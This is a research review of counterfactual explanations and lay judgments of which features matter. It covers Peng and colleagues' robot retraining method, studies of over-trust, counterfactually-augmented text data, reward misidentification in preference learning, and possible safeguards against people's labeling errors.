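The table compares changes in accuracy with changes in how people felt or what they did. The arrow in each row points from the first condition to the second. The Dublin experiments are the ones that used the alcohol and chemical apps.

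| Study | Conditions compared | Accuracy | Confidence, opinion or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ACTER* | Responsible action only → counterfactual sequence | 42% → 43% | More confident, explanations rated more useful |
| Hong and Roth | No explanation → GPT-4's explanation | 61% → 63% | Confidence 3.2 → 4.4 out of 5 |
| Warren and colleagues | "Because" statement → counterfactual | 61% → 64%, not significant | More satisfaction and trust |
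| Dublin experiments | Reversed app for chemicals → for alcohol | 52% → 42% | More confident |
| Röber and colleagues | No explanation → counterfactual ranges | No better at predicting the AI | Chose the AI more often |
| *GANterfactual-RL* | No counterfactuals → new counterfactual images | 0.80 → 1.65 out of 3 | Less satisfied, no better at choosing an agent |
| Amitai and colleagues | COViz → COViz with reward bars | 42% → 64% | Confidence 4.04 → 4.03 out of 5 |
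| Towers and colleagues | Description of next action → video | 29% → 53% | Rated understanding 3.50 → 3.56 out of 5 |
| Buçinca and colleagues | AI's reasons → contrastive explanation | 39% → 47% when later working alone | No significant difference in felt competence |
| Singh and colleagues | Snapshots → snapshots with generated images | 27% → 65% | More satisfaction and trust |
| Lee and Chew, students | Chart → chart with counterfactuals | Accepted 28 fewer of 50 wrong outputs and 4 fewer of 30 right ones | Stated trust 74 → 45 out of 100 (therapists included) |

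In the first five rows, people became more confident, more satisfied or more reliant without a clear gain in accuracy. In the next four, accuracy improved but people's feelings stayed the same or got worse. The Pac-Man study with counterfactual images is the clearest example. Accuracy and ratings improved together only in the coffee-making study.

The rows report different measures, so they can't be averaged. But someone who saw only the last column couldn't have told in which studies people learned more. Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people would willingly use an explanation, and people might have been reluctant to use the Pac-Man images.

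### Do counterfactuals cause over-trust?

The crash study is the main evidence that they do, and the paper calls the result "worrying". One of the Dublin experiments also supports this, since people rated counterfactuals as more helpful but did not predict any better.

However, other kinds of explanation have similar effects. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and others, which had more than 1,500 participants. Those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including its wrong ones.

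Counterfactuals can also lower people's opinion of a system. *EUCA* (2021) describes an experiment by Cai and others in which 1,150 laypeople used a program that guessed what they were drawing. Seeing similar drawings made people think that the AI was more capable and that they understood it better. Counterfactual examples didn't always improve their opinion of the AI, because the examples exposed its limitations. In the house-price study, single-value counterfactuals didn't significantly increase reliance.

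A counterfactual may also fail to convince people. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) tested one explaining why an app suggested temporal arteritis, a disease of the arteries in the head. People read that the app would have suggested a migraine if their scalp and jaw hadn't hurt. They understood this less well than a similar explanation for migraine. The researchers suspect people were still wondering whether something else, such as a stroke, could cause the pain.

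Giving people a reason to doubt the system may matter more than giving them a counterfactual explanation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which argue against the AI's answer. Showing them only when users rated their trust above 8 out of 10 reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in almost every setting. A contrastive pair in which the robot drops a mug might have a similar effect, because it shows the owner a failure.

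But most of these contrary results concern trust in the system, while the crash study measured confidence in one's own understanding. The same owner could show both effects. After watching the robot drop a glass mug and carry a ceramic one, the owner may rightly stop trusting it with glass but wrongly feel certain that it responds only to the material. Testing for this would require a group that saw no counterfactuals and a percentage confidence for every answer, and the crash study had neither.

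## A method for training agents on lay judgments of relevance

Peng and colleagues designed a method, Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation, that uses an owner's answer about what drives a robot's behavior to help retrain the robot. A confident mistake that might otherwise be harmless can therefore change what the robot does.

The aim is to save the owner work. A robot that has practiced only with ceramic and metal mugs could learn to handle others from thousands of new demonstrations, but no owner would supply them. Andi Peng, who led the project, says in *A faster way to teach a robot*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, that one mug should be enough instead of 30,000. The other training examples come from data augmentation, in which a program copies the single demonstration many times and changes the mug in each copy but not the actions. This teaches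 the policy to act the same way whatever the mug looks like, which is right only if the changed feature is irrelevant to the task.

### From one failure to many demonstrations

The method has five steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and the user reports that it failed.
2. The user demonstrates the task once, from the same starting point.
3. A program edits features of the starting scene and runs the policy on each version, looking for the smallest edit that makes the policy act as the user did.
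4. The user watches the failed run and the successful one, and says whether the edited feature should matter.
5. If it shouldn't, the program copies the user's demonstration with every available value of that feature and retrains the policy on the copies.

If the robot still fails, the cycle starts again. Written out in full, the smallest-edit search in step 3 is

minimize Σᵢⱼ 1[Φᵢⱼ(*s*) ≠ Φᵢⱼ(*s′*)], subject to |*a′ₜ* − *hₜ*| < ε at every step *t*

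where Φᵢⱼ(*s*) is the value of feature *j* of object *i* in the real starting scene *s*, and *s′* is the edited scene. The policy's action at step *t* of the edited run is *a′ₜ*, and the user's action at that step is *hₜ*.

In 2D Navigation, Peng and colleagues' simplest environment, an agent starts in the top left corner of a small image and has 20 steps to reach a colored goal in the bottom right. Suppose the agent learned from ten demonstrations with a red goal and now fails with a yellow one. The user demonstrates the 20 moves to the yellow goal, and the program tries the other colors.

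| Goal color | Features changed | Policy's moves match the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow (the real scene) | 0 | No |
| Green | 1 | No |
| Blue | 1 | No |
| Red | 1 | Yes |

The user sees the agent miss the yellow goal but reach a red one in the same place. If the user wanted the agent to "go to any goal", color is irrelevant, and the program turns the demonstration into four, one for each color. If the instruction was "go to the yellow goal", color matters, so the policy learns only from the original demonstration.

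In the most complex environment, objects come in 29 shapes and 81 colors, so a user who answers that an object's shape and color are both irrelevant turns one demonstration into as many as 2,349.

The search depends on a good demonstration. If the user strays outside the limit ε on 5 percent of steps, the right edit will pass on all 20 steps only 36 percent of the time. A user who moves a robot right and then down also won't match a policy that moves it down and then right, even if both reach the goal. The program would then find no edit, and the user might wrongly conclude that none of the listed features caused the failure. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem in their study by using an "oracle", a stand-in that always supplied the desired demonstration. They also suggest comparing whole paths instead of single steps.

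Real demonstrations are less tidy, and *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) assumes they contain noise and poor choices, so it lets the robot learn from actions close to the ones people showed. Demonstrations also take time. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator who repeats a demonstration after a failure must reset the scene and perform the whole task, so repeating it is optional, whereas Peng and colleagues' method requires a demonstration after every failure.

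### What people listed without counterfactuals

The researchers tested people in three simulated environments.

| Environment | The agent's task | Features that could change | Tasks per person in the main study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Navigation | Reach a goal object | Color | 3 |
| Minigrid | Pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal | Color | 3 |
| VIMA | Use a robot arm to put one object on another | Shape and color | 6 |

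In a pilot before the main study, five people each tried five VIMA tasks without seeing any counterfactuals. They had to select exactly the right set of features, and none did better than chance. If participants chose only among the shape and color of the two main objects, there were 16 possible answers, and random guessing would have got one or two of the 25 responses right. The pilot was very small and could have missed a modest ability, though someone who was good at the task would have stood out.

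The interviews afterwards were more informative than the scores. Two of the five participants had over-specified, listing more features than were relevant. For the instruction "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", the right answer was the shape of each object, but these participants added the colors. They said they included everything because they weren't sure how the features would affect the agent's behavior.

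The other three had under-specified, listing too few relevant features. When the instruction was to put an object on the blue pan, they selected the goal's color but not its shape. The goal in the scene they saw was a pan, and they didn't consider that it might be something else in another scene. People in the psychology experiments similarly tended to leave normal circumstances unchanged when imagining alternatives.

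The pilot suggests that people have trouble listing every feature that an ordinary request depends on. It doesn't show that they are bad at working out what drives an agent, because the right answers came from the instructions. A flower and a pan are relevant to the task whether or not the policy responds to their shapes, so participants who worried about the agent's behavior weren't answering the question the researchers scored.

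### Twenty people, two attempts at each task

For the main study, Peng and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 18 to 35, who took part in person at MIT. *How to Talk Robot*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes the participants as "random non-roboticists in the area". About a quarter had a technical background, and two (10 percent) had worked with machine learning. Nearly all were therefore laypeople in machine learning, but they were young and lived or worked near a technical university.

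Participants first learned about each environment, the features that could change and what a counterfactual demonstration was. In each task, one of three things had changed since the agent's training: a feature of an object, the addition of a distracting object, or something not on the feature list, such as an object's location. Participants watched the agent fail and named the features they thought had caused the failure, or answered "none". They also said whether those features should matter, given what an imagined user wanted. Then they saw the counterfactual demonstration and answered both questions again.

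A strength of the study is that it has separate questions about relevance to the agent and relevance to the task. Many of the experiments with classifiers and game-playing agents had questions only about the system.

Participants identified the cause significantly more often after seeing the counterfactual in all three environments (*p* < 0.001), with the largest gain in VIMA. Peng and colleagues' text gives *p*-values instead of percentages, but these imply a minimum gain. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the accuracies in two sets of *n* answers, and *q* is their average, the usual test statistic is

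χ² = *n*(*q*₂ − *q*₁)² / (2*q*(1 − *q*))

and it must exceed 10.83 for *p* to fall below 0.001. Twenty people with three tasks each gave 60 answers per attempt in 2D Navigation and in Minigrid. If accuracy averaged 50 percent over the two attempts, it must have risen by at least 30 percentage points. In VIMA, with 120 answers per attempt, the minimum is 21 points. A smaller rise would have been enough if both accuracies were close to 0 or 100 percent.

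This calculation, like the test itself, treats the answers as independent, although each person gave several. Someone who misunderstood an environment probably got more than one answer wrong. In the extreme case, where each person's answers in an environment were either all right or all wrong, there were effectively only 20 answers per attempt. A *p*-value just under 0.001 would then become about 0.06, or 0.18 in VIMA. The test could also have understated the evidence for improvement, because it ignored that the same people made both attempts, which usually makes an improvement easier to detect. Counting how many of the 20 people improved would have avoided both problems.

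Peng and colleagues describe a procedure in which the same people saw both the failures and the counterfactuals, always in the same order. They nevertheless call the design between-subject, which would mean that different people saw each. They report 240 responses, which is 20 people times 12 tasks, although everyone answered each task twice.

The gain therefore includes any benefit from a second attempt. That benefit was probably small, since thinking about the same failure again provides no new evidence about its cause. In the Space Invaders experiment, people who saw real screens also answered twice, and they did no better the second time. But asking people the same question again can suggest to them that their first answer was wrong. A group that answered twice without seeing a counterfactual would have shown how much a second attempt helps on its own.

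### How much the pair gave away

People had little chance of finding the cause from the failure alone, because a single recording can't rule out any feature. Poor answers on the first attempt are therefore weak evidence of how well people reason.

After the counterfactual step, participants had nearly all the evidence they needed. In eight of the 12 tasks, the successful run differed from the failed one only in what the program had edited. Participants already had a list of the features that could change, so they could answer correctly by spotting the difference and naming it. In the other four, the true cause wasn't on the list, so no valid counterfactual existed and the right answer was "none". Participants could infer this from the lack of a successful run.

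The scoring was also lenient. For a changed object, a correct answer had to include the right object and feature, but as Peng and colleagues word the rule, adding others was not penalized. A participant who listed everything, as two people in the pilot had tended to do, could still have scored well in most tasks.

According to MIT EECS, Peng thought the result was clear from the start because "humans are so good at this type of counterfactual reasoning". The experiment supports this for pairs with a single visible difference, even in scenes with dozens of possible shapes and colors. It doesn't show whether people could find the cause when several things differ, or without a list of possible causes.

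The method doesn't need people to find the cause, because the program has a record of which feature it edited. In Peng and colleagues' design, the program names that feature to the user, who then checks it. ASME describes the user's part as saying yes or no to a video. Running the policy can't show whether the feature should matter.

### Whether the feature should matter

In tasks where the changed feature was supposed to matter, such as going to a blue goal, participants correctly rejected the counterfactual, such as a red goal, 79 percent of the time. Eight of each person's 12 tasks involved a changed object or a distractor, and the researchers made the feature relevant in half of these, which gives four answers per person and 80 in total. About 63 of the 80 were correct, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is roughly 69 to 86 percent. That interval is too narrow if some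 people made the same mistake repeatedly.

Someone who always answered "it matters" would have scored 100 percent on these tasks, so the figure means little by itself. But participants gave significantly different answers when the same kind of change was supposed to be irrelevant (*p* < 0.001), so they were evidently considering the imagined user's wishes. This is the study's most useful finding about people, because it shows that they can recognize that a feature changed the agent's behavior and still judge separately whether it should have.

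An error rate of 21 percent is high for tasks in which the instruction often contained the answer. Some of the wording may have confused participants. One instruction was "go to the goal, ignore the *red* distractor", which a reasonable person could take to mean that the distractor was irrelevant. It was supposed to matter because the researchers had placed it in the agent's way, so the agent had to take account of it to get past.

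Real owners may find the judgment easier because they have no written instruction to interpret. But three people in the pilot under-specified, and owners might do the same. An owner who has only ever used one kind of mug may never have considered whether its shape matters.

The method also restricts what owners can say. They can ask the robot to ignore one color or all colors, but not to accept blue and green while rejecting red. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that real rooms may contain too many objects for anyone to list the features in advance. To shorten the search, their program first checked whether an object's presence affected the agent at all.

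### Retraining with simulated answers

The researchers then retrained policies and tested each on ten tasks drawn from those the imagined user wanted done. They used only cases where the changed feature was irrelevant to the task, and compared four ways of choosing what to alter in the copied demonstrations.

| Source of feedback | Feature altered in the copies |
|---|---|
| None | Chosen at random |
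| People who saw only the failure | The right feature as often as they had named it, otherwise random |
| People who also saw the counterfactual | The right feature as often as they had named it, otherwise random |
| Perfect feedback | Always the right feature |

Peng and colleagues found that more accurate feedback led to more efficient retraining. They simulated this feedback to match participants' accuracy in each condition and environment, rather than training any policy on participants' actual answers.

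The order of the results then follows almost automatically. Let *R* be a policy's average performance after random alterations and *B* its performance after altering the right feature. If people name the right feature with probability *q*, and the program treats each test task in one way or the other, the expected performance is

*qB* + (1 − *q*)*R*

For example, if a policy succeeds in nine of ten tasks with the right alterations and five of ten with random ones (invented rates), an accuracy of 40 percent gives 6.6 successes and 80 percent gives 8.2. A higher *q* improves performance whenever *B* is greater than *R*. The experiment therefore tested whether altering the right feature works better than altering random ones, which a researcher could test without any people.

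The simulation also replaced people's real mistakes with random ones. Actual participants might all have blamed the same conspicuous object, and retraining on that answer could be better or worse than retraining on a random feature. The simulated rates did not include the other judgment the method needs, which is whether the named feature should matter. If a participant had correctly named the color but then said it should matter, the program would not have made any copies.

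The simulation does support part of the method. If someone can identify a feature the policy should ignore, altering that feature in copies of one demonstration is an efficient way to teach the policy to ignore it. The study doesn't show how much of that benefit would remain with demonstrations and labels from real users.

### Replacing the user with a language model

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. In *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment*, a master's-level account of the same framework, Peng (2023) also reports that people diagnosed failures more accurately with the framework than from the robot's behavior alone, but this isn't an independent test.

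A related study, *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, used a different kind of explanation, a masked image showing what the agent was attending to. It asked people whether the agent had misunderstood the goal or didn't know how to reach it. People did significantly better when they saw the mask than when they saw only the agent's actions. Explanations other than counterfactuals may therefore also help people diagnose a failure.

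Later methods have mostly moved the judgment of relevance from people to language models. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) gave the language model GPT-4o descriptions of a robot's path and a path a person demonstrated, and asked which feature best explained the difference. The model then wrote code to measure that feature, and the robot learned how much weight to give it. This method, ALGAE, compares two paths in the same scene, so the difference points to what the person cares about rather than what the policy responds to. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best), it scored between 0.99 and 1.00 in three grid worlds when the goal moved, and 0.90 when a robot arm had to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop.

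In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), a language model estimates what matters to a particular person and can query them when its estimate is uncertain. The researchers tested this method in simulation, in a user study and on a real Spot robot, whereas the 2023 study used only simulations.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a method that lets people correct a robot in their own words. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add the laptop to the robot's list of features, broaden it to all electronics, and remove a bowl that no longer matters. Such edits can fix both errors from the pilot by adding features a person left out and dropping ones that don't belong. Adding features wasn't enough in the paper's tests. ALGAE, which can only add them, scored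 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. The new method did better overall than ALGAE and two other approaches, in an evaluation that included a real robot and people's natural corrections. But its users never have to work out what drives the robot, because they only complain about what it did and the language model infers which features should matter.

*It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) removes the user from this step. Its program alters the robot's input to find which features affect the policy's actions, then retrains the policy on selected cases using the actions from the original demonstrations. The method assumes that the alterations don't affect the task. If they included changing a mug from ceramic to glass, the robot would learn to treat the two alike, even if its owner considered the glass one a cup rather than a mug.

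## What lay judgments are worth as a training signal

The robot method of Peng and colleagues requires the owner to say explicitly that a feature is irrelevant. Several other systems ask people only what matters, and treat everything else as irrelevant. This is quicker, but the system learns to ignore anything a person forgets to mention.

### Marking what matters in a game

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, had people train game-playing agents this way. Their method, EXPAND, shows a trainer a recording of the agent. The trainer rates actions as good or bad and draws boxes around the objects that matter to the choice, such as a stop sign when a car should brake. In the driving game Enduro, software draws boxes around the cars and lanes, and the trainer only removes those that don't belong.

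The program then makes five copies of each image and blurs everything outside the boxes. It trains the agent to rate its actions the same way in every copy by penalizing

average of |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*fᵢ*(*s*), *a*)|

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the agent's estimate of the reward to come after action *a* in situation *s*, and *fᵢ*(*s*) is the *i*-th blurred copy. If blurring the background doesn't change the agent's estimates, the penalty is zero.

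The main tests used a programmed trainer that drew boxes around objects by fixed rules. Compared with methods that learn only from good and bad ratings, EXPAND needed 35 percent fewer samples in a taxi game and in Pong, and about a third fewer in Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same agent trained without boxes. Blurring or cropping images without regard to the boxes didn't help and sometimes hurt performance, so the benefit came from using the boxes to decide which parts of an image to leave unchanged.

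The human test had only three participants, all graduate students, who trained agents only on Enduro. In at most half an hour, they gave an average of 2,026 ratings with boxes, or 2,405 without, so drawing boxes added little time. The agents trained with boxes did better, although each method had only three runs. The test didn't measure how often the students boxed the wrong things. Each mistake would affect many images, because each response covers about 1.8 seconds of play and every image in that stretch gets five blurred copies.

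### Rewriting text to reverse its meaning

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired a much larger group of ordinary people, 713 workers on Mechanical Turk. For 65 cents each, workers rewrote movie reviews to reverse the verdict without making unnecessary changes. They might change "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". In effect, each worker judged the phrases they changed to be relevant to the verdict and the rest to be irrelevant.

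A classifier learns from both the original and the rewritten reviews. Suppose the word "horror" appears in 80 negative reviews and 20 positive ones. If the workers reverse all 100 verdicts but leave "horror" in place, the rewritten reviews add 80 positive and 20 negative examples. The word now appears in 100 reviews of each kind, so it no longer predicts the verdict. In the real data, this happened with both "horror" and "romantic".

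The researchers trained some classifiers on 3,400 reviews, half of them rewritten, and others on about as many ordinary reviews, then tested both groups on other kinds of text. These are the results for BERT, the strongest of the five types of classifier.

| Tested on | Trained on ordinary reviews | Trained on ordinary and rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
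| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Original movie reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |

The rewritten reviews helped in 14 of 15 comparisons across the five types of classifier and the three new kinds of text. Lay judgments of relevance can therefore improve a system, at least when people express them by rewriting text.

Two workers rewrote each review, and their edits overlapped by only 25.5 percent. The overlap was 41.6 percent for the shortest reviews and 16.2 percent for the longest. This suggests that each worker found only some of the phrases that mattered. It doesn't mean that most edits were wrong, since there are many ways to reverse a review and the researchers rejected only about 2 percent of the edits.

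### When people leave relevant features alone

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) later reported less encouraging results in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on workers' edits generalized no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and could be less robust to difficult examples.

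Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. One sentence describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza. A second sentence, that the two children are eating something, follows from it. A worker makes the second sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have made it false. But if workers always change the verb, the number appears equally often in true and false sentences. The same process that made "horror" uninformative then teaches the model to ignore numbers, even though they matter.

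To check this, researchers trained models on 700 examples and 700 edits that only inserted words, then tested them on other kinds of edit.

| Kind of edit in the test | Trained on ordinary data | Trained on insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting words | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Replacing single words | 75.2% | 67.8% |
| Adding or removing a negation | 69.3% | 55.0% |

Models generalized better when the researchers used more kinds of edit with the same total number of examples. So a varied set of judgments is more useful for training than the same number of similar ones. On the inference task, edited data was better than ordinary data only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. It slightly helped BERT but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger model, from 73.8 to 70.0 percent. Both models are old, and newer ones may benefit even less.

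The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut, which was that sentences containing "not" were more likely to be contradictions. On sentences that contained a negation but weren't contradictions, accuracy was 55.7 percent with the edited data and 63.3 percent without it.

Checking edits one at a time can't catch this. For their inference data, Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers check the label of every edited pair. "Drinking" passes this check because the label is correct. The problem is that nobody changed the number, which is visible only in the whole collection.

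Language models can supply some of the missing variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger, looser edits, which in some settings worked better than edits written by people. *SALAD* (2025) also has a language model write the edits, with a prompt that lists the words to consider changing. These words belong to the parts of speech that most affected accuracy in an earlier test. That test measures what affects a classifier's accuracy, so it can't reveal a feature that the classifier should use but never has.

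People can still judge counterfactual edits that a machine writes. In *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024), participants labeled such edits to teach a text classifier. The labels helped most where there were no labeled real examples. But participants didn't agree strongly on how to label emotions, so the researchers tested each classifier against the labels of the person who had taught it. A home robot should also be tested against the judgments of the person who taught it, since owners may want different things.

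### Saying which features decided a choice

Many systems learn from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options. A comparison doesn't record the reason for the choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people for the reason too, using imaginary mushrooms with six features, including color, shape and smell.

If someone prefers mushroom A and mentions only its color, the program treats the other five features as irrelevant. It swaps their values between the two mushrooms in every combination and keeps the preference the same. One answer can produce up to 2⁵ − 1 = 31 additional comparisons. The program uses only values from the original pair, because a feature that didn't matter in this choice might matter in another, and irrelevance is much harder to prove than relevance.

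The researchers tested the method with 36 people recruited online, in three groups of 12. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared them feature by feature, and the third did both and described the important features in words. The descriptions led to accurate rewards after fewer comparisons, especially when only one feature mattered.

Participants who wrote descriptions took no longer than those who only compared mushrooms, but those who compared features without writing descriptions did take longer. This is odd, because the description writers had to answer the same feature questions. With 12 people per group, differences between participants could explain it.

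However, the researchers gave these people a formula for tastiness and taught them to calculate scores with it, so they weren't expressing their own tastes. The study shows that people can report which features a known formula uses, which is easier than working out what their own wishes depend on. In the robot pilot, three of five people listed too few features even for a simple written instruction.

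### What comparisons alone can teach

Comparisons without reasons can teach a system to rely on the wrong features, even if every comparison is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the game CoinRun to illustrate the general problem. The coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin, and nothing in its training will distinguish the two.

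Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons from each task's true reward, trained a network to predict the preferences, and then trained a robot to maximize the network's score.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
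|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the training data for the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so a lower value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's usually meant a smaller distance between them. The network learned to reward the lower value instead of the smaller distance. The robot then made the value negative by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

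Judgments about features could be especially useful here. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features such as joint speeds from the input in the reaching task, performance improved greatly, and they suggest asking people which features to remove. But removal didn't help in the feeding task, because the main error there involved a relevant feature. Anyone would say the spoon's position matters, but that answer wouldn't have corrected how the network used it.

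### What each kind of mistake costs

A person can wrongly say that a feature is irrelevant to the task, or wrongly say that it matters. Suppose an owner wants the robot to go only to blue goals but says that color is irrelevant. The program copies the demonstration with red, green and yellow goals, and the robot learns to go to those too. If the owner instead says that color matters when any goal will do, the program makes no copies. The robot learns nothing false, but it still fails with some colors, so the owner has to spend extra effort on another demonstration.

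The feeding task shows how much a missing feature can matter. In one comparison, the robot succeeded 97.3 percent of the time when the reward network had information about the food on the spoon, and 4.0 percent of the time when the network didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 percent of the time without information about the food, so the failures came from what the network had learned to reward.

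Keeping an irrelevant feature can also do harm. In the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features left in. Marking too many features as relevant mostly wastes data if it only prevents copying, but it can do harm if the system has already started to rely on a misleading feature.

The robot study can help estimate how often an "irrelevant" label would be wrong. People in that study failed to recognize relevant features 21 percent of the time. Peng and colleagues don't give a matching figure for irrelevant features, so this estimate assumes that people recognize those 90 percent of the time. It also assumes that the program asks about 200 features, half of them relevant.

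| True status | Called irrelevant | Called relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 relevant features | 21 | 79 |
| 100 irrelevant features | 90 | 10 |

Of the 111 features called irrelevant, 21 (19 percent) actually matter. The 21 percent error rate could plausibly be as low as 14 or as high as 31 percent, so the share of wrong "irrelevant" labels could be between 13 and 26 percent.

The result depends even more on what share of the features are relevant. About 6 percent of "irrelevant" labels are wrong if 20 percent of features are relevant, and 48 percent are wrong if 80 percent are. Peng, Sun and colleagues argue that people's preferences usually depend on only a few features. But in the robot method, people judge only features that changed the robot's behavior, and a larger share of those may be relevant.

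The same numbers tell a designer when to act on a label. Let *b* be the benefit of copying a demonstration when the feature really is irrelevant, and *c* the harm when it isn't. Copying is worthwhile on average if

90*b* > 21*c*

or if a mistake costs less than about 4.3 times what a correct label gains. That may be true of a robot sorting toys. It is unlikely to be true of one carrying medicine, where ignoring the label on a bottle could hurt someone.

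### Asking more than one person

Taking a vote seems an obvious way to reduce mistakes. If three people each miss a relevant feature with probability *e* = 0.21, and their errors are independent, the majority misses it with probability

3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³ ≈ 0.11

But people often make the same mistakes, for example by overlooking whatever seems normal to them. Suppose that half the time all three give the same answer, which is wrong 21 percent of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. The majority is then wrong with probability

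½(0.21) + ½(0.11) ≈ 0.16

Asking 101 people instead of three would bring this down only to about 10.5 percent.

Shared errors also make agreement misleading. When three people agree about a relevant feature, they are wrong in 2 percent of cases if their errors are independent and in 15 percent if they share an answer half the time. A designer who always trusted unanimous answers would therefore let many shared mistakes through. Kaushik and colleagues accepted or rejected their edited sentence pairs without further checks when all three reviewers agreed, and checked the rest themselves. That is a reasonable way to save work, but the extra checks go to the pairs where shared errors are least likely.

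Robots that learn from demonstrations face a similar problem. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* describes an earlier method in which a robot copies the most common behavior in its data, and notes that this falls short if most of the data isn't expert behavior. Its own method assumes that all the teachers want the same thing, and so does voting on what is relevant to the task. If two owners call the glass object a mug and the third calls it a cup, a robot trained on the majority vote will not do what the third owner wants.

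Using language models instead of people doesn't remove the problem. Asking one model three times is unlikely to give three independent opinions, and different models may share errors if they were trained on similar text.

### Safeguards

The studies described here give direct evidence on some safeguards but not on others.

| Safeguard | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|
| A program tests relevance to the agent, and people judge only relevance to the task | Partly tested: people made the second judgment, but the researchers simulated the feedback used for retraining |
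| Questions with known answers | No direct evidence |
| A "can't tell" option | Trainers could decline to answer in EXPAND, but the researchers didn't test the effect; in simulation, skipping pairs in which both runs were poor did harm |
| Giving more weight to more accurate people | No direct evidence |
| Running the retrained policy in new situations | Tested in simulation, where it exposed serious failures |

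Having a program test what drives the agent is the easiest option to justify, because running the policy on an edited scene gives a better answer than a person's guess. This doesn't reduce the 21 percent error rate, because that rate already comes from judgments about what should matter.

Questions with known answers can identify people who aren't paying attention or have misunderstood the task. For example, a researcher can write the instruction "go to the blue goal" and check whether people say that color matters. But nobody can write such a question about an owner's wishes without already knowing them. The questions also have to include unusual cases, or people who share a blind spot will all pass.

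A "can't tell" option helps only if people use it mainly when they would otherwise be wrong. They may not, since confidence is only weakly linked to accuracy. In the Space Invaders experiment, people who saw real screens chose "can't tell" more often afterwards but gave just as many wrong answers. Skipped comparisons can also distort the data. Tien and colleagues simulated a user who skipped a comparison whenever both runs were poor. The learned reward predicted new comparisons at least as well as one trained on perfect answers, but the robot trained with it performed far worse.

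Giving accurate people more weight can work better than a simple vote. Suppose one person is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent, with independent errors. A majority vote is right 79 percent of the time, less often than the first person alone. The best weight for someone with accuracy *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives the first person more weight than the other two combined.

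It is hard to measure each person's accuracy well enough to weight their judgments by it. After 20 test questions, the estimate for someone who is right 79 percent of the time is still uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. Each participant in the robot study answered only about four questions of the relevant kind. Weighting also can't correct an error that everyone shares, and it may favor people who share the test writer's assumptions.

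The strongest evidence supports testing the retrained agent before anyone relies on it. Results from the three robot tasks show that it isn't enough to check whether a learned reward predicts more comparisons of the same kind. In one case, a network that was right on 99.5 percent of validation comparisons led to a worse policy than one that was right on 98.5 percent. The researchers found the failures by letting the robots act.

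A useful test would change each feature that the owner called irrelevant and show the owner what the robot then does. An owner who said that color didn't matter might change their mind after seeing the robot fetch the wrong mug. But a few tests can easily miss a problem. If the robot fails in 10 percent of situations, ten randomly chosen tests will miss the problem 35 percent of the time, and the owner would need 22 tests for a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

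Designers can also inspect a learned reward before letting a robot act on it. Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, describe a program that shows two courses of action from the same starting point and the score each would receive. For example, if driving straight scores 4 and swerving scores 2, a viewer may infer that the reward penalizes swerving. They tested the method in a simulated rescue from a burning building, using a neural network in place of a human viewer. The examples helped the network predict scores for new courses of action, though not perfectly. People may learn less from such examples. In the GPT-4 experiment, explanations that greatly helped language models predict answers barely helped the human volunteers.
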